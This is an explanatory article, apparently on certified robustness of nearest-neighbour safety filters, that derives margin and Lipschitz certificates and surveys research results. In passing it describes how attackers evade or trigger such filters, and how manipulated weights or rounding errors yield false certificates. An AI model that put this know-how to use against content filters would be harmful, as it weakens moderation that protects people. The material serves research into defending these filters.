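# Certified robustness of nearest-neighbour lookups in embedding-based safety filters: what a feature-space margin guarantees about the input

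## Embedding lookups, margins and certified radii

Many safety filters for text and images, including some in production moderation systems, compare each new item with stored examples that people have already judged, such as prompts asking for help with a weapon or pictures from a list of known abuse material. Comparing raw pixels or characters would catch only near copies, so the filter compares *embeddings*, which are vectors, often of several hundred numbers, that a neural network computes from each item. Training teaches the network to give similar items nearby vectors. A decision based on the distances between a new embedding and stored, labelled ones is called a *nearest-neighbour lookup*.

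People trying to get past such a filter can reword a sentence or alter some pixels, but they can't directly move the embedding vector. The filter, however, only measures distances between vectors. If an embedding lies deep inside the blocked region, small moves of the vector will not unblock the item, but depending on the network, a tiny change to the picture may still move the vector a long way. Researchers who work on *certified robustness* try to find, for a given input, a distance within which they can prove that no change to the input will alter the decision.

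### A toy filter

A filter with two labels, blocked and allowed, might store a few examples of each. Its *encoder* f maps an input x to an embedding f(x). Inputs belong to *instance space* (or input space), for example the set of all images of a given size, and embeddings belong to *feature space*. To decide about x, the filter measures the distance from f(x) to the stored embeddings. It can then copy the label of the closest item, which is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, or take a vote among the k closest items. Some filters store only blocked items and block x when the closest one is within a threshold distance of f(x).

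Suppose f(x) lies 0.4 from the nearest blocked item and 1.0 from the nearest allowed one, so the 1-nearest-neighbour rule blocks x. The *feature-space margin* d is the distance from f(x) to the nearest item with the other label minus the distance to the nearest item with the winning label. Here d = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Changes to the input also need a measure of size, which for images is a *norm*. The *l2 norm* of a change is the root of the summed squared pixel changes, or ordinary Euclidean length. The *l-infinity norm* is the largest single pixel change. Brightening all 784 pixels of a 28×28 grey image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a change with l-infinity norm 0.01 and l2 norm 0.28. For text, one option is the Levenshtein distance, which counts character insertions, deletions and replacements. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes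 that this distance satisfies all the axioms of a metric.

The *perturbation set* is the set of changes that a guarantee covers, such as every pixel change with l2 norm below 0.15, or every single-character edit. The guarantee gives no information about changes outside that set. Shifting a photograph sideways by two pixels barely changes how it looks, but the change can be very large in l2 norm and so fall outside the l2 limit.

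### Lower bounds from proofs, upper bounds from attacks

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the term robustness radius for the size of the smallest change to an input x that flips the decision. This radius is usually infeasible to compute exactly for a neural network. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete even for standard small architectures, so no known method avoids running times that grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

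A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, and a proof that no change below a given norm can succeed gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack succeeds with a change of norm 1.8 and a proof rules out any change below 0.9, the radius is between 0.9 and 1.8. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes attack and verification as the search for these upper and lower bounds. A *certified radius* is a proved lower bound, and a *certificate* is the proof, or the calculation that amounts to one, for a particular input.

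In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) test a 1-nearest-neighbour lookup on network features of handwritten digits. Their proof gave an average certified radius of 0.86, while their attack needed an average change of 1.82. They attribute the gap to the looseness of the proof and the attack's failure to find the smallest possible change.

A system has *empirical robustness* if it withstands the attacks that have been tried on it, but later attacks may be stronger. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested 49 published defences with a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and more than 30 percentage points lower in eight (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*). A correct proof remains valid as attacks improve,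 though it may cover much less.

### The half-margin lemma

The basic fact about lookups is that a 1-nearest-neighbour label survives every move of the embedding shorter than d/2.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Let the embedding move by a distance t. The new distance to any stored item is then at most the old distance plus t, because one could travel back to the old position first and go on from there. By the same reasoning it is at least the old distance minus t. Now write a for the old distance to the nearest item of the winning label:

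- that item is now at most a + t away;
- every item of the other label was at least a + d away, and is now at least a + d − t away.

The winning label keeps its lead as long as a + t < a + d − t, that is, t < d/2. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, prove the lemma along these lines for image search, and note that the nearest item may change during the move even though its label stays the same.

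In the toy filter, the embedding can therefore move by any distance under 0.3 without changing the label. The two distances alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because if f(x) lies on the straight line between the blocked and the allowed item, their midpoint is exactly 0.3 away, and the two labels tie there. In other positions the lemma is conservative, as Sitawarin and Wagner say of their own version. If the allowed item lies directly behind the blocked one, as seen from f(x), and there are no other items, the embedding must move 0.7 before the labels tie.

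### From the embedding back to the input

So far nothing has been said about x. To get there, one needs a limit on how strongly the encoder can stretch distances. A function f has *Lipschitz constant* L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, where the double bars stand for the norm. (Strictly, the constant is the smallest such L, and any larger number is only a Lipschitz bound. For a certificate a bound will do; it gives a smaller radius, but a valid one.) If the input changes by less than d/(2L), the embedding moves by less than L · d/(2L) = d/2, and by the lemma the label survives. The certified radius is therefore at least **d/(2L)**.

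With d = 0.6, the radius is 0.15 if L = 2 and 0.003 if L = 100. An 8-bit image stores each value as one of 256 levels, so on the 0-to-1 scale the smallest change to a single value is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A radius of 0.15 covers a shift of every pixel in a 28×28 grey image by one level, but a radius of 0.003 does not cover a one-level change in even one pixel. The second certificate is true but *vacuous*, because it covers no change of practical interest. If L is unknown, there is no guarantee, and a one-level change in one pixel could flip the decision even with a margin of 0.6.

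Khan and colleagues state the step in general form. If a classifier's decision is constant within distance ε of f(x), and the encoder f is L-Lipschitz around x, then the whole system's decision is constant within ε/L of x. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", which is fair, since the hard part is finding L. Usefully, their version requires the Lipschitz inequality to hold only between x and other inputs, not between every pair of inputs. Nearby inputs are enough. If L is valid only up to a distance R from x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and d/(2L).

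Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers. An upper bound is easier to compute, by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. Luo and colleagues describe this bound as certified but typically loose, because the worst case of one layer rarely coincides with the worst case of the next. Transformers, the architecture of most modern text encoders, present a further obstacle. Standard dot-product attention, in which each word's representation draws on the others, has no finite global constant, because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input.

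Engineers can train transformers to obey a Lipschitz bound, but a tight bound reduces accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters while constraining every weight matrix. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. A lookup with margin 0.6 and an L of that size would have a certified radius of 3 × 10^−265. A certificate can use only a proven bound, even though the network seems far more stable than this one suggests. On one large batch of text, its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline.

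Sampling many pairs of nearby inputs gives an estimate of L, but not one that can certify a radius. The largest stretch in the sample (the distance between two embeddings divided by the distance between their inputs) may be smaller than the true constant, and an L that is too small yields a radius that is too large. Khan and colleagues trained encoders with a penalty whenever the stretch between a training image and a noisy copy exceeded 0.032. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs still exceeded it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 95% did on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the average stretch was 0.081, so they report their robustness as empirical. The penalty did help on MNIST. Under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.20, the lookup kept about 53% accuracy, while every model trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. This is good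 evidence of robustness to that attack, but it doesn't rule out that another attack of the same size would succeed.

### Votes and thresholds

One odd or mislabelled stored example can decide a 1-nearest-neighbour lookup, which is a reason to let the k nearest examples vote. With two labels and an odd k = 2m − 1, a majority is m votes, so m = 2 when k = 3.

Let a be the distance from f(x) to the m-th nearest blocked item, and b the distance to the m-th nearest allowed item. Blocked wins exactly when a < b, because exactly one label has at least m items among the 2m − 1 nearest stored items, and it is the label whose m-th item is closer.

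Neither a nor b can change by more than the distance the embedding moves. If the embedding moves by t, the m blocked items that lay within a now lie within a + t, so the m-th nearest blocked item is at most a + t away. The same argument in reverse, starting from the new position, shows that it is at least a − t away. The rest of the proof is unchanged, with b − a in place of d. The vote stays the same for moves shorter than (b − a)/2, and the certified radius is (b − a)/(2L). If the second-nearest blocked item is at 0.7 and the second-nearest allowed item is at 1.2, a three-way vote stays the same for moves under 0.25, or for input changes under 0.125 when L = 2.

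Sitawarin and Wagner had left larger k as an open problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, use the same device of m-th nearest items to certify votes under a learned linear distance. An exact answer would require checking a number of neighbour sets that grows exponentially with k, but the running time of their bound does not depend on k. They also show that the bound holds for more than two labels. The same is true here if we pool all the rival labels into one, because a label with m of the 2m − 1 votes wins however the rest are split.

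Under a threshold rule, the filter blocks x when the nearest stored blocked item lies within a distance τ. The filter compares one changing distance with a fixed number, so a move in the embedding counts once instead of twice. The *threshold slack* is the gap between that distance and τ, and the certified radius is slack/L. With τ = 0.6 and L = 2, the toy input at distance 0.4 has slack 0.2 and a radius of 0.1, while a harmless input at distance 0.9 has slack 0.3 and a radius of 0.15.

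An attacker can change a listed item until it no longer matches (*evasion*) or make an unrelated item match (*collision*). Raising the threshold τ increases the margin against evasion and reduces the margin against collision by the same amount, so moving it cannot improve protection against both.

A filter can also combine the rules. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a lookup that copies the label of the nearest example if that example lies within τ, and otherwise answers "don't know". A copied label stays the same as long as the nearest example with that label remains within τ and closer than any example with a different label. The embedding can therefore safely move by the smaller of d/2 and the slack. In the toy filter these are 0.3 and 0.2, so the embedding can safely move by 0.2.

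### Cosine similarity and the choice of scale

Many systems compare embeddings by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The triangle inequality does not apply to it directly. For vectors u and v of length 1, however, expanding the square gives

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so the distance is √(2 − 2 cos(u, v)). The toy distances of 0.4 and 1.0 correspond to similarities of 0.92 and 0.50, and the threshold of 0.6 corresponds to 0.82. Both measures put the stored items in the same order. The margin is another matter: 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42 is a difference of cosines, and half of it guarantees nothing in the lemma's terms. One has to convert first and subtract afterwards.

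Encoders do not always produce vectors of length 1, so many systems divide each vector by its length. This step is part of the encoder and contributes to L. Moving a vector of length 0.01 sideways by 0.01 turns it through 45 degrees and shifts its normalised version by about 0.77, which exceeds the toy filter's allowance of 0.3. If every raw vector has length at least s, normalising multiplies L by at most 1/s. If the lengths can be arbitrarily close to zero, this argument gives no finite bound. Luo and colleagues describe a similar defect in layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that divides by the spread of its inputs. Its sensitivity grows without bound as that spread approaches zero.

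For embeddings without a fixed length, the units of feature space are arbitrary. Multiplying every embedding in the toy filter by ten raises the distances to 4 and 10 and the margin from 0.6 to 6, but it also raises L from 2 to 20, so the certified radius is still 6/(2 · 20) = 0.15. (Under a threshold rule, τ has to grow tenfold too.) Conversely, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) observes, any L-Lipschitz map is a rescaled 1-Lipschitz map. The margins of two encoders therefore can't be meaningfully compared without their Lipschitz constants, and an L of 1 does not by itself show that an encoder is more robust.

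In Sitawarin and Wagner's digit experiment, margins shrank even though the network had a Lipschitz bound of 1 at every layer. That bound let them run the lookup at any depth and certify a radius of d/2. The average certified radius was 0.96 on the raw pixels but 0.39 at the network's narrowest layer, while accuracy rose only from 96.8% to 97.5%. The network stayed within its bound but moved different digits closer together. Khan and colleagues warn of the same effect in training, where reducing L also shrinks the margin. At the extreme of L = 0, the encoder maps every input to the same point, which leaves no margin.

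### Constant decisions and correct decisions

A certificate proves that the decision is constant within the certified radius, but not that it is correct. The derivation of d/(2L) uses the label that the lookup returned, whether or not that label is right for x. A filter that allows everything, for example, has an infinite radius at every input. Similarly, if the encoder puts a harmful message among the allowed examples, far from anything blocked, the message receives a large certified radius for the wrong label, and its sender does not need to perturb it.

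*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* points out that only a constant classifier can have a guaranteed radius everywhere. It proposes measuring *astuteness* instead, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a robustness radius of at least r. Counting the correctly classified inputs whose certified radius is at least r gives a proved figure for astuteness. This measure suits a moderation filter better than average radius, which can be high even when the filter confidently misclassifies many items.

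### Randomized smoothing

When an encoder has no usable L, *randomized smoothing* can provide a certificate while treating the network as a black box. Delattre and Cao (2025) explain in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* that the method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. If the winning label has probability p and the runner-up has probability q under this noise, the outcome of the vote cannot change within an l2 radius of (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)], where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This works because, after a small shift of the input, the new cloud of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one. With two labels the formula becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give a radius of about 0.58. In Delattre and Cao's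 comparison, smoothing certifies radii of up to about 3, against about 0.5 for networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds. It requires between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the network for each input. Since those runs only estimate p, the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The guarantee covers only the voting system, so it does not apply if an operator deploys the network without the vote. Voting requires labels, and an encoder returns vectors, so Wu and colleagues average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead.

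## Nearest neighbours under a linear distance, where the radius can be computed exactly

The simplest lookup has no encoder and compares raw inputs, such as the pixels of two images. Instance space and feature space are therefore the same, and an algorithm can find the smallest label-changing perturbation exactly, so a certificate can be compared with the true radius. With a linear encoder, the geometry is almost as simple, but a large margin no longer implies a large radius.

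### One quadratic program per stored item

Let x be the input, a any stored item with the label that x receives, and b any stored item with another label. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x and succeeds once some b is at least as close to x + δ as every a. The points equally far from one a and one b form a hyperplane midway between them (a line in two dimensions). Several such hyperplanes bound the region where a given b is nearest, and the point of that region closest to x may lie at a corner. Wang and colleagues (2019) show that the smallest perturbation does not always lie on the straight line from x to some b, contrary to an earlier paper by Sitawarin and Wagner, and that searching along those lines can overestimate the radius by an arbitrarily large factor.

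Their own method takes one b at a time and solves

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖² for every a.

The term ‖x + δ‖² cancels from both sides, which leaves constraints that are linear in δ. For each b, the problem is then a convex quadratic program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. The smallest ‖δ‖ over all b is the exact radius.

Suppose x = (0, 0), the same-label items are (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the only b is (2, 2). The two constraints simplify to δ₁ ≥ 1 and δ₂ ≥ 1. The shortest perturbation that meets both is (1, 1), with length √2 ≈ 1.41. The half-margin lemma certifies only (2.83 − 2)/2 ≈ 0.41.

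### Certificates from the dual problem

Solving every program exactly is slow, but a proof of robustness doesn't require it. Write each constraint as c(δ) ≥ 0 and attach to it a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier. For any δ that satisfies the constraints, subtracting the products λ·c(δ) can only lower the objective:

½‖δ‖² ≥ ½‖δ‖² − Σ λ·c(δ) ≥ D(λ).

D(λ) is the minimum of the middle expression over all δ, ignoring the constraints, and it has a closed formula. Finding the λ that maximizes D(λ) is the *dual* problem. For any non-negative λ, optimal or not, this b cannot win with a perturbation shorter than √(2D(λ)). Choosing a λ for each b and taking the smallest of these bounds gives a certified radius.

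In the example, D(λ) = λ₁ + λ₂ − ½(λ₁² + λ₂²). Setting λ = (1, 0) gives D = ½ and a certified radius of 1, while λ = (1, 1) gives D = 1 and the exact radius of √2. The best multipliers reach the exact value whenever no b coincides with an a.

Wang and colleagues' quick verifier allows only one non-zero multiplier for each b. The resulting bound is the distance from x to the farthest of the midway surfaces that separate it from b, which can be computed without optimisation. They compared it with the exact radius on 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the exact radius averaged 1.491 and the quick bound 1.370, or 92% of the exact value. On Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 1.128 and 1.073, or 95%. An attack that moved each MNIST digit straight towards a nearby item of another class had to move it 1.851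 on average.

The dual bounds also speed up the exact computation. Each MNIST test image has about 54,000 stored digits with other labels, and there is one quadratic program for each. The algorithm starts with the program for the nearest b. Its solution is a working attack, so the size of that attack is an upper bound on the radius. The algorithm can then skip every b whose dual bound is larger than this upper bound. On average it solved 2.53 programs per image.

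For the l-infinity norm, the programs become linear. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1, the exact 1-nearest-neighbour error on MNIST rose from 3.41% to 27.06%. A small convolutional network had a lower initial error of 1.07%, but an attack raised it to 81.68%, and the verification method that Wang and colleagues used could not certify any images. On Fashion-MNIST, the lookup's exact error under the same perturbation was 78.25%, so an exactly computed radius may still be small. Wang and colleagues also say that raw-pixel lookups have poor accuracy on more complex images, such as colour photographs.

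### Votes among more neighbours

When k = 3, an attacker must make two b's closer to the input than all the a's except one, which the attacker can choose. Each choice of two b's and one a gives a separate quadratic program, so the number of programs grows exponentially with k.

Wang and colleagues extend the quick bound instead. With k = 2m − 1 votes, the other label wins only if m of its items are each closer to the perturbed input than all but at most m − 1 of the a's. For each b, the verifier therefore takes the m-th largest distance to a midway surface, since the m − 1 a's with the largest distances can be left out. It then takes the m-th smallest of these values, because the attacker needs m b's.

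On images of the digits 0 and 8, this bound fell slightly from 2.268 at k = 1 to 2.183 at k = 9. The best attack tested needed a perturbation of 2.494 at k = 1 and 3.786 at k = 9. The true radius at k = 9 could lie anywhere between 2.183 and 3.786, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra votes help.

Closing this gap exactly takes a lot of computation. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies the equivalent problem of finding the nearest input with a different label. For Euclidean distance, it gives an algorithm whose running time is n^O(k), where n is the size of the problem. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but under widely believed assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on k. If distance is instead the sum of absolute coordinate differences (the l1 norm), deciding whether any input within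 a given distance has a different label is NP-complete.

More stored data can also reduce the radius. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* proves that, for any fixed k, the robustness radius tends to zero as the data grow wherever both labels occur with positive probability, because examples of both labels eventually lie arbitrarily close to every input there. If k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples, robustness approaches that of the best possible classifier. For MNIST's 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels, this is about 22,700 neighbours before any constants, and the paper describes such values as too high to use. It instead proposes keeping k = 1 and deleting stored examples until those with opposite labels are at least a set distance apart.

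### A learned linear distance

Raw pixel distance gives every pixel equal weight. *Metric learning* adjusts the weights to labelled data, most often through a Mahalanobis distance,

d_M(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)),

where M is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that the expression under the root is never negative. Any such M can be written as GᵀG, and then d_M(x, y) = ‖Gx − Gy‖. The lookup is an ordinary Euclidean one on the embeddings Gx, and the encoder is the linear map G.

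The attacker still changes x. To find the smallest perturbation that brings x at least as close to b as to a, expand both squared distances at x + δ. The terms quadratic in δ cancel again, and the condition becomes

δᵀM(b − a) ≥ ½[d_M(x, b)² − d_M(x, a)²].

This inequality describes a half-space, and the shortest way into it runs in the direction M(b − a). If x starts closer to a, the length of that perturbation is

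r(a, b) = [d_M(x, b)² − d_M(x, a)²] / (2‖M(a − b)‖).

For b to become the nearest item, x + δ must enter the half-spaces of every a, so ‖δ‖ is at least the largest r(a, b) over all a. The attacker can choose any b, so the certified radius is the minimum over b of the maximum over a of r(a, b). This radius is exact when there is only one a and one b. Wang and colleagues derive this formula in their 2020 paper and build their certificate for votes on it.

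### A larger margin with a smaller radius

Suppose x = (0, 0), a = (1, 0) and b = (3, 0.2). Under the ordinary distance, where M is the identity matrix, a is 1 away from x and b is about 3.01 away, so the margin is about 2.0. The radius is (9.04 − 1)/(2 × 2.01) ≈ 2.0.

Now let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10,000, which is equivalent to multiplying the second coordinate of every input by 100 before measuring distance. The distance to a is still 1, but the distance to b is now √(9 + 400) ≈ 20.2, so the margin rises to about 19.2. The vector M(a − b) is (−2, −2000), which has length about 2000, so the radius falls to (409 − 1)/(2 × 2000) ≈ 0.10.

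Moving x to (0, 0.102) confirms this. The squared distance to a is 1 + 10,000 × 0.102² = 105.04, and the squared distance to b is 9 + 10,000 × 0.098² = 105.04, so a and b are equally close. At (0, 0.103), b is closer.

The learned distance makes the margin almost ten times as large but the radius about twenty times smaller. Nearly all of the new margin comes from the difference of 0.2 in the second coordinate, and an attacker can cross half of that difference with a perturbation of about 0.1. The general rule d/(2L) also gives a smaller radius for the learned distance, since L is 1 for the identity and 100 for the second matrix. The radii it certifies, 1.0 and 0.096, are valid but smaller than the exact radii.

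Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*, make this argument against many metric-learning methods, which push items with different labels apart in feature space until a margin separates them, in the hope that the lookup will then work well on new data. Since such a margin may not protect the input, Yang and colleagues propose measuring the margin in input space instead. For an input x and a pair a, b, they find the *support point*, the closest point to x in input space that is equally far from a and b under the learned distance. Its Euclidean distance from x is r(a, b), which they call the adversarial margin.

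Their training method adds a penalty whenever the adversarial margin of a correctly placed training item is below a target τ. They added it to *large margin nearest neighbour* (LMNN), a standard method that enlarges the feature-space margin. On 2,000 MNIST test images, the average adversarial margin rose from 0.153 to 0.223 and accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.2%. On recordings of spoken letters, the average margin rose from 0.110 to 0.125. With Gaussian noise added to the test data, the penalty improved LMNN's accuracy on all ten smaller datasets they tried.

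The noise tests are weak evidence about robustness to attackers. Under the strongest spherical noise on MNIST, the average perturbation had norm 0.294, more than the average adversarial margin, yet accuracy with the penalty dropped only from 91.2% to 90.8%. Random noise spreads over all 784 pixels, so its component along any single direction is typically about 0.294/√784 ≈ 0.01, whereas an attacker would put the whole 0.294 into the direction M(b − a).

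### Training a distance for its certified radius

Wang and colleagues (2020) train G to increase the certified radius, which measures the worst case directly. They call the method adversarially robust metric learning (ARML). For each training item, the algorithm picks a random nearby item a with the same label and a random nearby item b with a different label, then computes r(a, b) with the current G. It adjusts G by gradient descent on a loss that falls as the radius grows. The training item itself cannot serve as a, because every item would then be its own nearest neighbour.

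For a 1-nearest-neighbour lookup, the exact radius can be computed under any Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that are already misclassified or that a perturbation of at most the given l2 norm can cause to be misclassified.

| Distance | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (nothing learned) | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 52.1% |
| Neighbourhood components analysis | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% |
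| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Local Fisher discriminant analysis | 15.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 45.5% |

LMNN and the plain Euclidean distance are almost equally accurate on unaltered digits, but at a perturbation of 0.5, LMNN fails on 64.1% of them and the Euclidean distance on 11.2%. Because the radii are exact, the difference cannot come from loose bounds. This is the same effect as in the two-dimensional example, but with a standard method on real data.

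ARML had the lowest error, or tied for it, at every non-zero radius on all six datasets. Its advantage over the Euclidean distance was sometimes small. On Pendigits, a set of pen-written digits, the errors at radius 0.3 were 59.8% for ARML and 60.6% for the Euclidean distance. Much of ARML's benefit is that it improves accuracy without the loss of robustness that other learned distances cause.

With k = 11, the exact radius is impractical to compute, and the bounds are far apart. For ARML on MNIST at radius 1.5, the certified error was 53.7%, while an attack that uses only the predicted labels produced an error of 10.9%. The paper leaves certificates for nonlinear metrics to future work.

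### Learned prototypes

Instead of storing its training examples, a lookup can learn a smaller set of representative points and copy the label of the closest one. This is called a *nearest-prototype classifier*. In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) certify these classifiers with the same bound as the half-margin lemma, using one extra arithmetic operation per input. They report certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 15 seconds, the time randomized smoothing needed for one image.

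The guarantee covers perturbations measured by the classifier's own distance. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if this is a learned distance ‖Q(x − w)‖ to a prototype w, robustness under it does not imply robustness under an ordinary norm.

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) replace half the margin with the distance to the half-space and account for pixel values being limited to between 0 and 1. On an MNIST model with 4,000 prototypes, the mean certified l2 radius was 0.39 using half the margin, 1.86 using the half-space formula and 1.96 with the pixel limits added, against an exact value of 1.99. The choice of proof also affected the share of test images certified as correct and robust more than the choice of model did. Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% of MNIST test images for one of their models at radius 1.58. Voráček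 and Hein computed the exact figure for that model as 67.1%. Their own trained prototypes reached 73.0%, and a lookup on the raw training images reached 47.3%.

They also built a classifier on LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares images by their normalised features in a fixed neural network and agrees with human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. On CIFAR-10, this classifier was 80.3% accurate and was certifiably robust on 40.5% of test images to perturbations that are small in LPIPS distance. An earlier network trained against LPIPS attacks was 9.8% accurate under attack.

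The certificate did not carry over to pixels. Accuracy was 49% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. LPIPS is a nonlinear encoder followed by a Euclidean distance, so no half-space formula can convert its radius into a pixel distance.

### Rounding errors

All of these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacks linear classifiers, which choose a label by the sign of w·x + c and have the exact radius |w·x + c|/‖w‖. The half-space formula has the same form, with w proportional to M(b − a). The attack moves x by the computed radius in the direction w, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. If rounding has made the computed radius slightly too large, one of these values may flip the label.

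The attack's success rate against an exact certificate should be zero. On classifiers with random weights, it succeeded in about 50% of cases when the perturbation's norm was measured with ordinary code, which can itself round the norm down, and in about 5% when a guaranteed upper bound on the norm was used. On classifiers trained to separate two MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% with ordinary code and 0.16% with the upper bound.

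Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety constant from the radius is not safe in general, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. The error was in the thirteenth decimal place in one MNIST case, but it reached about 1,000 in a linear model they constructed. They instead use interval arithmetic, in which the program computes guaranteed lower and upper limits at every step and reports the lower limit of the radius. With this method, the attack on random classifiers never succeeded.

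Rounding can also make a Lipschitz bound wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network that has two tiny weights of opposite sign and changes its label as the input crosses zero. An earlier certifier computed a Lipschitz bound of 0, which would imply that no perturbation could change the label. The verified certifier returns a safe bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

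*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that even a verified certifier can issue false certificates when the network runs in floating point. On three normally trained image networks, Murray found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice, but a search at the usual radii found none. Murray then gave the MNIST network very large internal constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating point. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same manipulation produced at least 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

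This risk is minor for an operator who trains the model, but real for anyone who certifies weights supplied by someone else. A larger Lipschitz constant would not help, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's own certifier adds a separate bound on the rounding error across the whole certified ball. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and takes milliseconds per input.

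## Nearest neighbours on deep network features, where the encoder has no useful bound

Lookups on raw pixels or under a learned linear distance have exact or nearly exact radii, but they classify complex images poorly. Deep networks supply much better features, but no simple formula converts a distance between those features into a distance between images. One early response was to treat agreement among neighbours as a sign that an input was safe.

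### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

A deep network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) reasoned that an attacked image starts out close to the original and ends up among images of another class, so some layer must have moved it there. Their method, DkNN, checks every layer for signs of this.

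DkNN runs a test image x through a trained network and records each layer's output. At each layer, it finds the 75 training images whose outputs are closest to that of x by cosine similarity. For each candidate label j, it then counts the neighbours across all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).

Papernot and McDaniel judge whether a count is high by using a calibration set of labelled images (750 for handwritten digits). They compute the nonconformity of each calibration image with its true label. The score p_j(x) is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j). DkNN predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's *credibility*.

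With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are sixes, the label 6 has a nonconformity of 10, and if 600 of the 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, the credibility is 0.8. An attacked six whose neighbours are sixes in the first two layers and fives in the last two has a nonconformity of 150 for both 5 and 6. Few ordinary images have values that high, so its credibility is close to zero.

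Papernot and McDaniel expected the neighbour search to make attacks harder because an attacker would have to match the training data at every layer. They thought the first layers would be harder to match without changing what the image shows, because those layers respond to simple features such as edges. They also saw the search as an alternative to proving small Lipschitz constants for each layer, an approach that in earlier work had either made networks hard to train or improved robustness only slightly.

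The first tests were encouraging. DkNN was about as accurate as the network alone (99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST). It gave pictures of letters an average credibility of 6%, while the network's output probabilities for them averaged 33%. An attack on the network that changed each pixel by up to 0.25 reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7% and DkNN's to 16.8%, but DkNN gave most of its errors low credibility. Under another attack, DkNN was still 94.4% accurate.

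Those attacks targeted the network and did not account for the neighbour search, so Papernot and McDaniel added one that altered an image until its first-layer output resembled that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with pixel changes of up to 0.3, and on 70.0% of images from SVHN (photographed house numbers) with changes of up to 0.1. They judged that the successful images had become ambiguous or now showed a different digit, and counted this in the method's favour.

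### The 2019 re-evaluation

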